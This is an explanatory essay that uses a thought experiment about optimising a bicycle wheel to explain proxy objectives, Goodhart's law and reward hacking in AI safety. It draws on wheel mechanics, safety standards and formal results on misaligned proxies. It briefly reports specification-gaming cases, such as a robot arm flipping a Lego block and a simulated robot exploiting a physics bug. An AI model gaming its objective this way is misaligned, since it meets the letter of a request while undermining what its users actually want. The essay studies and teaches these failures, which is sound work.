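# Why simple objective functions leave out the conditions of real use: the bicycle wheel example

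## What is the bicycle wheel example about?

The bicycle wheel example is a thought experiment about optimisation, the search for the best version of something. A person who wants a wheel to ride on writes "minimise weight, subject to carrying 100 kg" and gives this to a program that searches through possible wheels. The program returns the lightest wheel that holds 100 kg. The wheel meets the request exactly, but it collapses in the first corner or rusts through in its first winter on salted roads. She didn't mention corners or salt because anyone who asks for a bicycle wheel takes them for granted.

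The story is made up and can't prove anything about real wheels or software. It matters for AI safety because people direct AI systems in much the same way. Someone defines a score, and training adjusts the system until it scores well. A wheel is a useful example because most people can see at once what the request left out.

In software, the omission can go unnoticed for a while. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon's engineers trained it on the résumés of past hires, and discovered only after several months that it gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The engineers wanted high ratings for strong candidates, but had in effect asked for high ratings for candidates who resembled past hires.

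### The request as an optimisation problem

*Limits of Optimization* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2023) describes optimisation as finding the best available object with respect to an objective function, the rule that gives each candidate a score. In the rider's request, the score is weight, and lower is better. The 100 kg is a constraint, a condition that a candidate must meet to count. The optimiser is whatever does the searching. It might be an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the better designs; gradient descent, which changes a design step by step in the direction that improves the score; or a trained AI system.

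Textbooks write such problems in a standard form, which *Efficiency Is the Enemy* reproduces: minimise f₀(x), subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ bᵢ for each of m constraints. For the wheel, x is the list of numbers that describes one design (how many spokes, how thick, how deep a rim and so on) and f₀(x) is its mass. A mass of 100 kg presses down with about 981 newtons. If P(x) stands for the downward load at which wheel x fails, the whole request comes to this:

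minimise mass(x), subject to 981 / P(x) ≤ 1

P(x) / 981 is the wheel's safety factor, the load it can bear divided by the load its designer expects. The constraint requires only that this number be at least 1. Nothing else about the wheel enters the formula, so two wheels of equal mass that both pass rank equally, even if one would last a week and the other ten years. *Efficiency Is the Enemy* adds that optimisation textbooks probably don't discuss how to get from a real problem to this form, which is the step where the rider went wrong.

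Machine learning systems are also optimised for an objective, which engineers usually call a loss function when training should make it small and a reward function when training should make it large. Rudner and Toner distinguish between what the designer wants, what the designer writes down, and what the system then does. In their example, the designer wants a robot to move a mug to a new place within a certain time without breaking the mug or anything around it. The written objective might reward the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalise it for being slow or for putting the mug in the wrong place. This objective is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what someone wants. "Lightest wheel that holds 100 kg" is also a proxy. The full specification is everything the designer gives the optimiser, including the objective, the constraints and the test conditions.

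*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes the same point about most real-world uses of AI. It also raises a separate worry, that because of errors in training, a model does not perfectly satisfy even the objective it was given. The wheel example leaves out such errors, since its optimiser satisfies the objective perfectly and the rider still falls.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once someone makes it a target. *Goodhart's Law*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a Soviet story about a factory that was graded on the number of shoes it made and began making large numbers of tiny ones. Low weight is a fair sign of quality among the wheels in a shop, because their makers have already weeded out the ones that break, but it becomes a poor sign of it when a program searches for low weight alone.

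In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use that term for behaviour that meets the letter of a specification but misses its purpose. In one of their cases, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over instead.

### What the rider left unsaid

If asked what else she wanted, the rider would probably say she meant a wheel for use in the real world. That phrase covers a great deal, and people who write safety rules have had to turn it into tests. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) publishes test methods for bicycle wheels and rims, and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Bicycle Requirements Business Guidance* summarises the American legal requirements.

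Cornering pushes the rim of a wheel sideways, and ISO's static strength test also loads the wheel sideways, not down. The tester pushes on the rim at right angles to the wheel with 250 newtons (370 for a mountain bike) for one minute, then measures how far out of place the rim has stayed. The American test uses a side load about eight times as large, 450 pounds-force or roughly 2,000 newtons, but a wheel passes if the tyre and spokes stay on the rim. Riders also hit kerbs, and ISO's impact test strikes the rim between two spokes with about 40 joules, roughly the energy of a 4 kg weight falling one metre.

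The conditions of use also include what people do to bicycles when they aren't riding them. In CPSC's drop test for small "sidewalk bicycles", the bicycle is dropped three times from one foot onto pavement with weights on the seat and handlebars, and more times onto each side without them. Amateurs also fit wheels. The American rules require that an adult of normal intelligence and ability be able to assemble the bicycle, and that a rider be able to see whether the quick-release lever that clamps the wheel to the frame is locked.

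In use, a wheel is also exposed to heat, rain, road salt and grit. For wheels made of composites such as carbon fibre, ISO prescribes four hours in a chamber at 80 °C and four hours of cooling, after which the tester measures the rim again. ISO lists no wheel test for rain, salt or grit, though a rider in a wet country expects a wheel to survive them.

Wheels wear through repeated use. Each turn loads and unloads every spoke, and a wheel 2.1 metres around completes a million turns in 2,100 km, which a commuter riding ten kilometres a day covers in 210 days. Spokes also work loose, and rim brake pads grind away the rim's braking surface. ISO describes a fatigue test with 750,000 impacts under a load of 640 newtons, but places it in an informative annex for city and trekking bicycles, so a manufacturer can claim conformity without running it.

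Last, the wheel has to fit the parts around it. The tyre must stay on, which ISO tests by inflating the assembly to 110% of its maximum pressure and holding it there for at least five minutes. The wheel must clear the fork, by at least a sixteenth of an inch under the American rules. If it has a composite rim and a rim brake, it must withstand the heat of braking. ISO's test puts about 25 watt-hours into the rim in roughly three minutes, or about 500 watts. ISO's companion document on complete bicycles (ISO, 2023) also includes a road test of the assembled bicycle. But ISO deliberately avoided standardising components, so a wheel could pass every wheel test and still not fit the rider's frame.

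### Three gaps between the score and the ride

A wheel can score well but work badly for its rider because the objective omits a property, the tests omit a condition, or the simulator scoring it is wrong. These problems need different fixes, so it is useful to distinguish them.

Suppose the rider wants to fit the wheel herself, with ordinary tools. Her request includes ease of fitting in neither the score nor the constraints, so the optimiser will make the wheel harder to fit if that saves a gram. Designers sometimes leave properties out on purpose. *Integrating Deep Learning into CAD/CAE System* (2020) describes software that generated large numbers of car wheels by optimising their shape for stiffness, and then analysed how the three-dimensional versions vibrate, because the car company required it. The paper acknowledges that a new wheel also needs checks on aerodynamics and strength under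 impact. Its method generates designs first and evaluates them afterwards, partly because too many requirements at the start would reduce the variety of designs. Such an omission does little harm as long as somebody carries out the later checks.

The rider's specification does include strength, but only under a single load case (one assumed set of forces and supports), in which her weight presses straight down. It leaves out cornering, when the force comes from the side.

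*When Generative Design Backfires* makes this complaint about real products. Volkswagen had exhibited an old Microbus with wheels from generative design software, which proposes shapes to suit the loads and limits an engineer enters, and reported an 18% weight saving over earlier designs. The article objects that the software's successes may hold only for one particular load case. Its clearest example is a General Motors seat-belt bracket whose long thin members look well suited to the pull of a crash but not to being crushed when somebody sits on them. This is an engineering judgement based on how the parts look, and the article reports no test in which the bracket or the wheels failed.

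Even if the rider adds the cornering load, the program still tests wheels only in a simulator, a computer model that predicts how each wheel would behave, and the model may be wrong. If the simulator checks only whether the metal is overstressed and ignores buckling, the sudden sideways collapse of a thin part under compression, the program will approve a rim that folds on the road. *When Generative Design Backfires* found this weakness in the commercial software of its day. None of the designs its author had seen seemed able to cope with buckling.

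Errors of this kind also occur in AI research. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulated physics allowed. They blame the false assumption behind the bug, and note that such assumptions often concern details the designer never considered.

These categories overlap a little. The wheel that rusts, for example, could be a case of a missing property (corrosion resistance) or a missing test condition (strength after a winter of salt). A workable rule is to classify each failure by its fix. A missing property requires a new term in the objective or a new constraint, while a missing condition requires running an existing test in new circumstances. If the right test is already there but gives the wrong result, the error is in the simulator.

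### Why a wheelbuilder seldom makes these mistakes

A human wheelbuilder given the same one-line request would most likely produce a fairly ordinary light wheel. She would make small changes to wheels that already survive real use, so her design would suit those conditions without her having to write them out or even think about them.

Cartwheel makers could know that a wheel needed a certain shape without knowing why. George Sturt took over his father's wheelwright's shop in Farnham, in southern England, in 1884, and later wrote a book about it. Cartwheels of the time had a "dish", a slight cone shape, and soon fell apart without it. *Restoring The Wheelwright's Shop* (Bullard, 2020) quotes Sturt's recollection that his men took great care over the dish, but that none of them, himself included, could have explained why it was necessary.

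Sturt eventually found a reason for the dish, according to Bryan Lawson's *How designers think*. A horse's gait throws the cart from side to side with each stride, and a dished wheel can bear that sideways thrust as well as the downward load. Colonial Williamsburg's *Wheels and Riding Carts* gives the same explanation for the carts of eighteenth-century Virginia. The sideways thrust corresponds to the cornering load that the rider forgot, and the wheelwrights had dealt with it without being able to name it. Later writers found further advantages in the dish, and Lawson doubts that there is any one true reason for it. The wheelwrights' knowledge had built up through talk. Bullard quotes Sturt on the carters, smiths and farmers who discussed the details in farmyards and tap-rooms and passed on what they understood, presumably often from wheels that had broken.

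Human good sense does not always prevent over-optimization. *Don't Over-Optimize Things* describes Bob planning the fastest possible journey for Alice. Although he starts with a good deal of unspoken knowledge about how people travel, his plans get worse the harder he tries to shorten the journey, until he is considering clearing a street for use as a runway and having Alice skydive onto the roof of her hotel.

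Some bicycle designs fail simply because they are too weak. *FRAMED* (2022) reports simulations of 4,118 geometrically valid bicycle frames, of which 3,419, or 83%, had a safety factor below 1 in at least one load case. It observes that designers often may not realise a frame is too weak until they physically test it. These were simulated frames, so the figure isn't direct evidence about professional wheelbuilders. But it suggests that the wheelbuilder owes her good record less to foresight than to staying close to designs that other people have already broken and improved. She would have fewer such designs to follow if she used an unfamiliar material. Both heat tests in ISO's list apply only to composite wheels or rims, probably because builders of metal wheels seldom had to worry about heat.

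## What would an optimiser do to a wheel judged only on weight and one load?

If the program can change the wheel's size, it will choose a very small wheel. Ford's doctoral thesis on the mechanics of bicycle wheels, *Reinventing the Wheel* (2018), shows that among wheels of the same proportions and materials, smaller wheels are stronger for their weight. It quotes the engineer Jim Papadopoulos, who remarked that a furniture caster is several times as "efficient" as a typical bicycle wheel. A caster therefore meets the rider's request for the lightest wheel that holds 100 kg better than any wheel she could ride on.

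Other dimensions also go to extremes when nothing restrains them. According to Ford, the hub becomes about as wide as the wheel is tall, the wall of the rim thins to nothing, and the number of spokes grows without limit as each one's thickness shrinks towards zero. Ford had to fix most of these dimensions by hand before optimising anything. Suppose the rider fixes the diameter, asks for ordinary wire spokes and leaves the rest to the program.

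### How a spoked wheel carries a load

A bicycle spoke is a steel wire about 2 mm thick. It is strong when pulled, but a small push makes it buckle, and then it can carry almost no load. Wooden spokes had to be thick to avoid buckling, which made early wheels very heavy. In 1869 a French mechanic, Eugene Meyer, patented a wheel with wire spokes that the builder tightens in advance. This built-in tension, called pretension, lets a thin wire support a push by losing some of its tension.

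In Ford's example of a typical road wheel, each spoke starts with a tension of 800 newtons. When the ground pushes up on the rim, the bottom spoke loses tension equal to 44% of the load. The spokes on either side of it lose about 24% each, the next pair about 3% each, and the rest change little. The rider's load of 981 newtons would therefore reduce the bottom spoke's tension by about 430 newtons, to 370. At a load of about 1,800 newtons that spoke would go slack, and any further load would fall on its neighbours.

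Pretension also compresses the rim, with a force roughly equal to the number of spokes times the tension in each, divided by 2π. For 36 spokes at 800 newtons, that is about 4,600 newtons, more than four times the rider's weight. A thin ring under that much compression tends to buckle sideways into a saddle shape, which cyclists call a taco. The spokes hold the rim in place because they slant outwards to the two ends of the hub.

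### The bracing angle

Each end of the hub has a flange, which is a disc with holes in it. Half the spokes run to the left flange and half to the right. The bracing angle, a, is the angle between a spoke and the plane of the wheel.

Suppose the rim moves sideways by a small distance u. A spoke at angle a stretches by only u sin a. If k is the spoke's own stiffness, in newtons per millimetre of stretch, its pull rises by k u sin a. Only a fraction sin a of that extra pull acts sideways, so the spoke resists the movement with a force of k u sin² a. The same reasoning for a movement in the plane of the wheel, directly away from the hub, gives k u cos² a. The two stiffnesses, as fractions of k, are:

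| Bracing angle | In the plane (cos² a) | Sideways (sin² a) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3° | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| 6° | 0.989 | 0.011 |
| 9° | 0.976 | 0.024 |
| 45° | 0.500 | 0.500 |

On a front hub with flanges 6 cm apart, the spokes would lean about six degrees out of the wheel's plane. An objective function that counts only in-plane stiffness is highest when that angle is zero and every spoke lies in one flat plane. Going from six degrees to zero raises the score by about 1%, from 0.989 to 1, but removes all the sideways stiffness that comes from stretching the spokes.

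Minimising weight, the rider's score, also leads the program to flatten the wheel, as maximising stiffness would. If the wheel must keep a given in-plane stiffness, the spokes of a flatter wheel can be both shorter and thinner. Their length varies as 1/cos a and the cross-section they need as 1/cos³ a, so their mass varies as 1/cos⁴ a. Reducing a from 6° to zero cuts that mass by about 2%. Thirty-six plain steel spokes weigh about 260 grams, so the program removes the bracing to save roughly six grams.

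This is a plausible way to score a wheel. Jobst Brandt's manual *The Bicycle Wheel* (1981) illustrated wheel mechanics with a two-dimensional computer model, which, as Ford points out, left out sideways movement. The omission did no harm because Brandt was explaining existing wheels, not searching for new ones. *Integrating Deep Learning into CAD/CAE System* did search for new car wheels, and scored them in a flat front view under forces pressing on the rim and shearing along it. The later vibration analysis measured how fast each wheel vibrates sideways, which the flat view leaves out.

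### What still holds a flat wheel up

The wheel still has some sideways resistance at zero degrees. The rim is a fairly stiff ring, so it resists bending into a saddle shape. The spokes also resist being pushed sideways because they are under tension, like a guitar string, even though they hardly stretch.

Neither helps much when the whole rim tilts. A ring can tilt about a diameter without bending, and the spokes in a flat wheel swing with it. In Ford's equations, spoke tension resists tilting in proportion to R/l − 1, where R is the radius of the rim and l is the length of a spoke. This is about 0.09 with a hub flange 5 cm across, and would be zero if the spokes all met at a point.

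Tightening the spokes does not solve the problem, because it also compresses the rim. Ford gives a formula for the tension at which a rim buckles with no outside load. For a flat wheel with 36 spokes and a rim whose stiffness Ford measured, the formula gives about 400 newtons per spoke. A builder could not tighten the spokes to the usual 800 newtons, because the rim would buckle before the wheel was finished.

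The flat wheel probably can't even carry the rider's 100 kg. Ford found that a wheel pressed straight down usually fails by moving sideways. If no spoke goes slack first, the load at which the rim buckles is roughly the wheel's sideways stiffness times its radius. For the flat wheel, this is less than 500 newtons at any spoke tension, about half the load she asked for. The estimate is rough because Ford checked the formula on wheels with normal bracing.

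The rider's single load case contains some information about sideways strength, but it affects the result only if the simulator includes sideways buckling. With such a simulator, the optimiser would reject the flat wheel even though the rider never mentioned corners. It still wouldn't return an ordinary wheel, because by the same rough arithmetic a bracing angle of about one degree is enough to hold 981 newtons. At one degree, the spokes supply about a thirty-sixth of the sideways stiffness they supply at six.

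### Adding a side load

Suppose the rider adds a side load to account for cornering. A side load can greatly reduce the vertical load a real wheel can hold. Ford crushed three identically built wheels in a machine made by students at Northwestern University, applying a steady sideways force to each rim. Two wheels with a side force of 58 newtons held vertical loads of 4,490 and 4,390 newtons before they buckled. The third, with a side force of 220 newtons, held 3,510, which is 880 to 980 newtons less. Only one wheel was tested at the higher side force, so this is weak evidence for the size of the effect, though theory predicts its direction.

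The new best design depends on how she words the addition. If the wheel must withstand a stated side force, the program widens the bracing angle only enough to meet that requirement. If she makes sideways stiffness the score instead, the program widens the angle much further. For a fixed amount of metal in the spokes, sideways stiffness varies as sin² a × cos² a, where a is the bracing angle, and is greatest at 45°. The hub would then be about 60 cm wide, too wide for any ordinary bicycle. Ford avoids this by fixing the hub's width, which in practice depends on the space in the frame. The rider would have to add that limit as well.

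The size of the side load used in the test also affects how tight the spokes should be. Tighter spokes can make a wheel less stiff, although many cyclists believe the opposite. Ford found that sideways stiffness fell from a maximum of 97 newtons per millimetre to 76 as the tension rose to 1,067 newtons, because the compressed rim was closer to buckling. If the test force is tiny, the best wheel therefore has rather loose spokes, which go slack in a hard corner.

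A better test is the largest side force the wheel can bear before any spoke goes slack. That force is roughly proportional to T(1 − T/T_c), where T is the spoke tension and T_c is the tension that would buckle the rim, so it is greatest when T is half of T_c. Ford notes that wheelbuilders' advice to tighten the spokes until the rim starts to go out of line, then back off, already gave a tension near this value.

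The choice of score also changes how mass is divided between the rim and the spokes. When Ford optimised for sideways stiffness alone, the best wheels had light rims and heavy spokes. For vertical strength, the rim and the spokes needed roughly equal mass.

### Loads that reverse and move

A test that pushes the rim only to the right would favour a lopsided wheel. Rear wheels are already lopsided, because the sprockets take up room on one side of the hub. The spokes on that side lie closer to the plane of the wheel, and on a typical wheel they carry about 1.5 times the tension of the others. For small forces the wheel is equally stiff in both directions. But when the rim moves towards the sprockets, the spokes on that side start out tighter and shorten less for each millimetre of movement. The rim can therefore move 2.25 times (1.5 × 1.5) as far in that direction as in the other before a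 spoke goes slack. A program tested only with pushes to the right could exploit this difference. Adding an equal push to the left brings back a symmetrical wheel, at least where there are no sprockets.

The load also has to move around the rim, since wheels turn. Svensson's master's thesis, *Using Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithms to Evolve Lacing Patterns for Bicycle Wheels* (2015), used an evolutionary algorithm to search for ways to arrange spokes between hub and rim. According to Ford, the simulated loads always acted at the same places, and some of the evolved wheels bunched their spokes there, which would suit only a wheel that doesn't turn. The search also found the common "three-cross" pattern, in which each spoke crosses three others, and Svensson reports that the wheels evolved with more objectives were the best.

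### Fatigue and corrosion

Even with loads from every direction, the rider's specification so far requires the wheel to survive each load only once. Ford writes that most wheel failures follow a gradual build-up of fatigue damage, especially in the spokes. With her whole weight on the wheel, the spoke at the bottom loses and regains about 430 newtons of tension at every turn. The stress swings by about 137 newtons per square millimetre in a 2 mm spoke, and by about 244 in a 1.5 mm spoke carrying the same share of the load. A fatigue requirement therefore stops the program from thinning the spokes as far as a single load would allow, or makes it leave extra metal where they tend to break. The spokes in Ford's test wheels had extra metal at the ends, where they were 2.0 mm thick, compared with 1.7 mm in between.

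But fatigue also depends on how the wheel is built. Bending a spoke into shape leaves parts of it under high stress, which shortens its life. In an article on the subject, Brandt recommends briefly stretching the spokes hard after tightening them, so that these parts yield slightly and settle at a lower stress. He dismisses a light squeeze as worthless. Two wheels with the same dimensions could therefore last for very different lengths of time. Spoke thickness and bracing angle don't capture this difference, so the rider would have to add the stretching step to the list of things the program can choose.

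Corrosion also changes the design. If rust removes 0.05 mm from the surface, a 2 mm spoke loses about 10% of its cross-section and a 1.5 mm spoke about 13%. The thin parts that a weight score favours are weakened most, so the program must either thicken them or use another material. Stainless steel weighs about as much as ordinary steel, so the program has no reason to prefer it until the rider adds a corrosion test to her score. If the program can choose among metals, it may choose a very expensive one, because she has not mentioned price. She has also not mentioned kerbs or the heat of braking.

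### Wheels that people have optimised

Real attempts to optimise wheels have also included some conditions in the score and left out others. The simplest is Wiener's *Reinventing the Wheel*, a light-hearted programming project with the same title as Ford's thesis. Wiener described a wheel as a polygon with 20 corners and used gradient descent to adjust each corner's distance from the centre. The score was the speed of a simulated car after 1,000 simulation steps, with a constant turning force on the wheel and no slipping.

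Wiener's code rescales every wheel to the same average radius, so that changing the size has no effect. Without this rescaling, a smaller wheel would score better, since the same turning force pushes harder at a smaller radius, and the program would shrink the wheel towards Papadopoulos's caster. The simulated wheel has no material, so it can't break or wear out, and the code sets gravity to zero, so a paper wheel would score as well as a steel one. These omissions are reasonable for a project about shape, and Wiener expected the answer to be a circle. But even the best shape depends on the road, and Wiener ends the project by asking whether a suitably bumpy surface would produce a square wheel.

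In *Topology optimization for a bicycle wheel*, Dan Martin (2020) of the Rochester Institute of Technology optimised a wheel for two load cases. One was hard braking, which presses on the rim and drags along it, and the other was a sideways skid, which presses on the rim and pushes it to the side. Martin used software that removes material from a solid block to maximise stiffness for a set volume of material. The resulting wheel has no pretension, and its thick members can take a push directly.

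The best shape changed with the relative sizes of these loads, so someone had to decide how much braking should count relative to skidding. The software can't work that out from the loads. Martin analysed the finished shape, found that the highest stresses in the two cases differed by less than 0.6 newtons per square millimetre, and concluded that the wheel handles both equally well. The small difference shows that the design is balanced between the two cases, but not that the stress is low enough in either. The check also used the same load cases that had shaped the wheel, so it could not reveal a missing one. Martin made a scale model but reports no physical test of it, and the score left out fatigue, impact and weather.

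Volkswagen's wheels for its converted Microbus were full-size metal castings. Autodesk, which makes the generative design software, says the aim was to maximise strength while minimising weight. Besides the narrow load case, *When Generative Design Backfires* objects to the comparison behind the 18% weight saving. It argues that a fair test would compare the wheels with other lightweight ones, and that replacing steel with aluminium in the same shape would save more than 60%. But that suggestion is also based only on weight. Aluminium is about a third as stiff as steel, so a wheel of the same shape would bend about three times as much.

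The article's mechanical argument is better. A straight member under tension is the lightest way to carry a load, which is why bicycle spokes are straight and smooth. The Microbus wheels have bent, lumpy arms. Bent arms can still carry a load if they are thick, but that takes more metal.

Volkswagen and Autodesk checked more than the article describes. In *Volkswagen Reshapes Classic Microbus with Generative Design*, Wong (2019) quotes Paul Sohi of Autodesk, who said the shape was so unusual that the team extensively verified its load capacity and safety factor and simulated events such as crashes. Sohi's employer sells the software, and neither Wong nor Autodesk gives the loads, the safety factor or any road test results. Sohi also said the wheels took four months, whereas a new wheel normally takes at least a year because of testing. Some of the time may have been saved by skipping tests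 that a show car didn't need.

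## Why do the properties left out of an objective get worse instead of staying as they were?

The program flattened the wheel only because bracing it would have added about six grams and the rider's objective penalised weight. The objective didn't reward sideways weakness itself. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general version of this explanation. The things people care about compete for limited resources, so an optimiser scored on only some of them will take resources from the rest.

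### The model and its first theorem

In this model, a human cares about L attributes of the world. For a wheel, these might include strength, fatigue life and resistance to rust. A state s is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute, and the true utility U(s) measures how good that state is for the human. More of any attribute is always better. A robot, which here means any AI system, changes the state on the human's behalf, but it works from a proxy that covers only J of the attributes, where J is less than L.

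A cost function C(s) represents the limit on resources. It also rises with every attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot changes the state gradually and eventually maximizes the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how it searches, so their results apply to both gradient descent and evolutionary algorithms.

The paper's first theorem is that if the state settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. To see why, suppose the proxy leaves out rust resistance, and the robot has settled on a wheel that still has some. Removing a little rust resistance wouldn't change the proxy, but it would free some of the resource. Spending that on strength, which the proxy includes, would raise the proxy. So the robot hadn't reached the highest possible score, which contradicts the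 assumption that it had settled.

The argument assumes that a program can improve its score by reducing one attribute by itself, which isn't always possible in a real wheel. A thicker spoke is both stronger and slower to fatigue, so a program scored on strength will also preserve some fatigue life. Paint colour doesn't affect weight, so it can stay as it was. The attributes most likely to get worse are those that need material of their own, such as tolerance of rust, which requires extra metal.

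### Dividing 1,000 grams

Suppose the rider has 1,000 g of material to divide among radial strength, sideways strength, fatigue life and corrosion margin, and each gram can improve only one of them. The value of each property is the square root of the grams used for it, so the first few grams matter most, and the wheel's true value is the sum of the four. An even split gives a true value of 4 × √250, or 63.2. The proxy includes only the two kinds of strength, which contribute 31.6 of this.

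The optimiser now moves material from the two unmeasured properties to the two measured ones:

| Grams on each measured property | Grams on each unmeasured property | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 31.6 | 63.2 |
| 300 | 200 | 34.6 | 62.9 |
| 375 | 125 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| 450 | 50 | 42.4 | 56.6 |
| 490 | 10 | 44.3 | 50.6 |
| 500 | 0 | 44.7 | 44.7 |

The proxy rises by 13.1 points while the true value falls by 18.5. Most of that fall comes from moving the second half of the material, which lowers the true value by 16.4 points, compared with only 2.2 for the first half. The last ten grams taken from each unmeasured property add less than half a point to the proxy and lower the true value by almost six. Someone who checked the wheel halfway through would see little wrong with it, but stopping there would avoid most of the loss.

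Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the term "sensitivity" for how much true utility changes when an attribute gets a little more of the resource. When the material is split evenly, an extra gram adds the same true utility whichever property it goes to. With 490 g on each measured property and 10 g on each unmeasured one, an extra gram adds seven times as much true utility on an unmeasured property, but the optimiser keeps moving material to the measured properties because the proxy includes only those.

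Adding up the four values favours the optimised wheel, because it lets extra strength make up for rust. It is probably closer to the truth that a wheel is only as good as its worst property. By that measure, its value starts at 15.8, drops to 11.2 halfway through and ends at zero. The final wheel is very strong on the day it is built but has no protection against rust or fatigue.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the four compete for users' limited attention. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because well-being is extremely hard to measure. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. It eventually falls whichever two of the four attributes they choose.

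### How bad the outcome can get

An attribute can reach its floor without much harm if the floor is high or nobody cares much about the attribute. The second theorem describes when the harm has no limit.

The theorem requires that, for every level of utility u, the set of states that the resource limit allows and that are worth at least u is compact. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. If this condition holds, optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually push true utility down to any given u or below, however low u is, provided that some missing attribute can fall low enough. If the condition fails, an optimiser can push at least one incomplete proxy to its limit without pushing true utility that low.

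The proof extends the earlier argument. Compactness guarantees that one of the states worth at least u has the highest proxy score among them. From that state, lowering a missing attribute makes room to raise a measured one. If the missing attribute's minimum is low enough, the resulting state is possible and has a higher proxy score than any state worth at least u. An optimiser that maximises the proxy must therefore end in a state worth less than u.

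This second theorem doesn't apply to the 1,000 g wheel because the corrosion margin can't weigh less than zero grams. If the true value is the sum of the four values, optimising the proxy never takes it below 44.7. Reviewers of the paper's 2020 conference version raised related worries in comments published by NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted it. They questioned how far the results applied to current real-world settings and found the conditions not very transparent.

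Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is the wrong condition, partly because it is too weak to show that anything will get worse. In Neth's example, the true utility is the sum of two features, x and y, which cannot go below zero and must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Compactness holds, and the proxy is x alone. Maximising the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. If the world started at x = 3 and y = 3, utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. But if it started at x = 2 and y = 2, utility rises from 4 to about 4.25, so optimising the proxy is better than doing nothing.

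The other objection is that compactness is too strong a condition, because it rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value. The theorem doesn't guarantee a loss for these functions. For example, the value of the weakest-link wheel can't fall below zero, so it doesn't satisfy the condition, although optimising the proxy ruins the wheel completely.

Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some feature missing from the proxy is above its floor today and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. Together with the first theorem, this implies that optimising the proxy all the way leaves things worse than they are now. Both the evenly split wheel and the weakest-link wheel meet the condition. For the evenly split wheel, the best possible design with no corrosion margin divides the material equally among the other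 three properties, which gives 54.8, well below today's 63.2.

A wheel that starts out bad enough still gains value overall when the proxy is optimised. For example, a wheel with only 100 g on each property wastes the other 600 g and is worth 40. Optimising the proxy raises its value to 44.7, which is better for the rider but still 18.5 short of the best possible wheel. Neth measures the loss from using a proxy by comparing the result with both the current state and the best possible one. By the second measure, it would be worth sacrificing up to 18.5 points to measure fatigue and corrosion properly.

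Actual Balance seems the more useful condition for engineering, because a designer can often judge whether a product with none of some property would be worse than the current one, but judging whether a set of states is compact is harder. But both arguments are about the long run, when the proxy has gone as high as it can, and neither shows where the harm begins.

### Evidence from bicycle frames

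Simulated bicycle frames show something similar in a real design problem. The 83% failure rate in *FRAMED*, mentioned earlier, is for designers' frames with randomised tube thicknesses, not for the frames as originally designed. Over 99% of the original designs had the same tube thicknesses, mainly because the drawing software made little use of them. The researchers replaced these with random values between 0.5 and 10 mm, favouring thin tubes. They also warn of errors in the safety factors, because the calculated stresses at the tube joints did not fully settle as they refined the simulation.

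The data suggest that mass is a poor guide to strength. Frames that passed and frames that failed had very similar spreads of mass. The heaviest frame, an artistic design nearly three metres long, weighed 22.83 kg and had a safety factor below 0.1. The lightest frame that passed weighed 1.6 kg and had safety factors of 2.42 and 2.99, but it was very small and may have been meant for a child. *FRAMED* warns that anyone optimising these numbers needs suitable constraints, because a program can reach the "optimum" just by shrinking the frame towards nothing, much as the rider's program would shrink her wheel to a caster.

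Regenwetter, Abu Obaideh and Ahmed (2023), in *MCD*, tested what happens when a search leaves strength out. Their software starts from an existing design and looks for changes that would meet a stated target. They gave it a steel road frame weighing 4.26 kg, with a safety factor of 1.24. Its down tube, which runs from the front of the frame to the pedals, was too thin, and other parts were heavier than necessary to compensate. They first asked for a frame about 30% lighter, under 3 kg. Then they added a minimum safety factor of 1.5, and finally they also required the frame to stay steel. Each time they picked three varied designs from the results:

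| Request | Mean mass | Mean safety factor | Down tube wall | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 4.26 kg | 1.24 | 0.52 mm | Steel |
| Under 3 kg | 2.0 kg | 0.52 | 0.52 mm | Steel |
| Under 3 kg, safety factor at least 1.5 | 2.3 kg | 1.8 | 1.81–2.46 mm | Aluminium or titanium |
| The same, steel only | 2.7 kg | 1.9 | 2.44–3.38 mm | Steel |

When the request covered only mass, all three frames had safety factors below 1, the lowest being 0.27. The search had removed metal from other parts of the frame and left the down tube as thin as before. When the request also included safety, the search thickened the down tube, which let it lighten other parts safely. The new frames were lighter and stronger than the original, so the original, like the wheel that wasted 600 g, had room to improve in both respects. Strength fell in the first search only because the request left it out.

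The second request still left out price. All three frames changed from steel to aluminium or titanium, which Regenwetter and colleagues think would probably raise the cost significantly. The researchers had no cost model to add to the request, so they kept the material fixed instead.

These samples are small, and a model trained on *FRAMED*'s simulations predicted the safety factors. The predictions cover a single load case, in which the forces lie in the plane of the frame, so a frame with a predicted safety factor of 1.9 might still fail when a rider stands on one pedal.

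Regenwetter and colleagues also compared their software with an ordinary optimiser when neither was given a list of geometric rules, such as that parts must not overlap. Only 15% of the ordinary optimiser's designs satisfied all the rules, and in some of its designs the pedals got in the way of steering the front wheel. With their own software, 35% of designs satisfied all the rules. It favours designs that resemble the starting frame and other existing bicycles, which is also how the wheelbuilder meets conditions she never writes down.

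### How rarely a proxy is completely safe

Carefully choosing a proxy that leaves out only things that don't matter much might avoid these problems. Skalse, Howe and colleagues studied when this works in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy "unhackable" if raising the proxy score can never lower the true one. A proxy is hackable if it ranks any two possible behaviours in the opposite order from the true reward.

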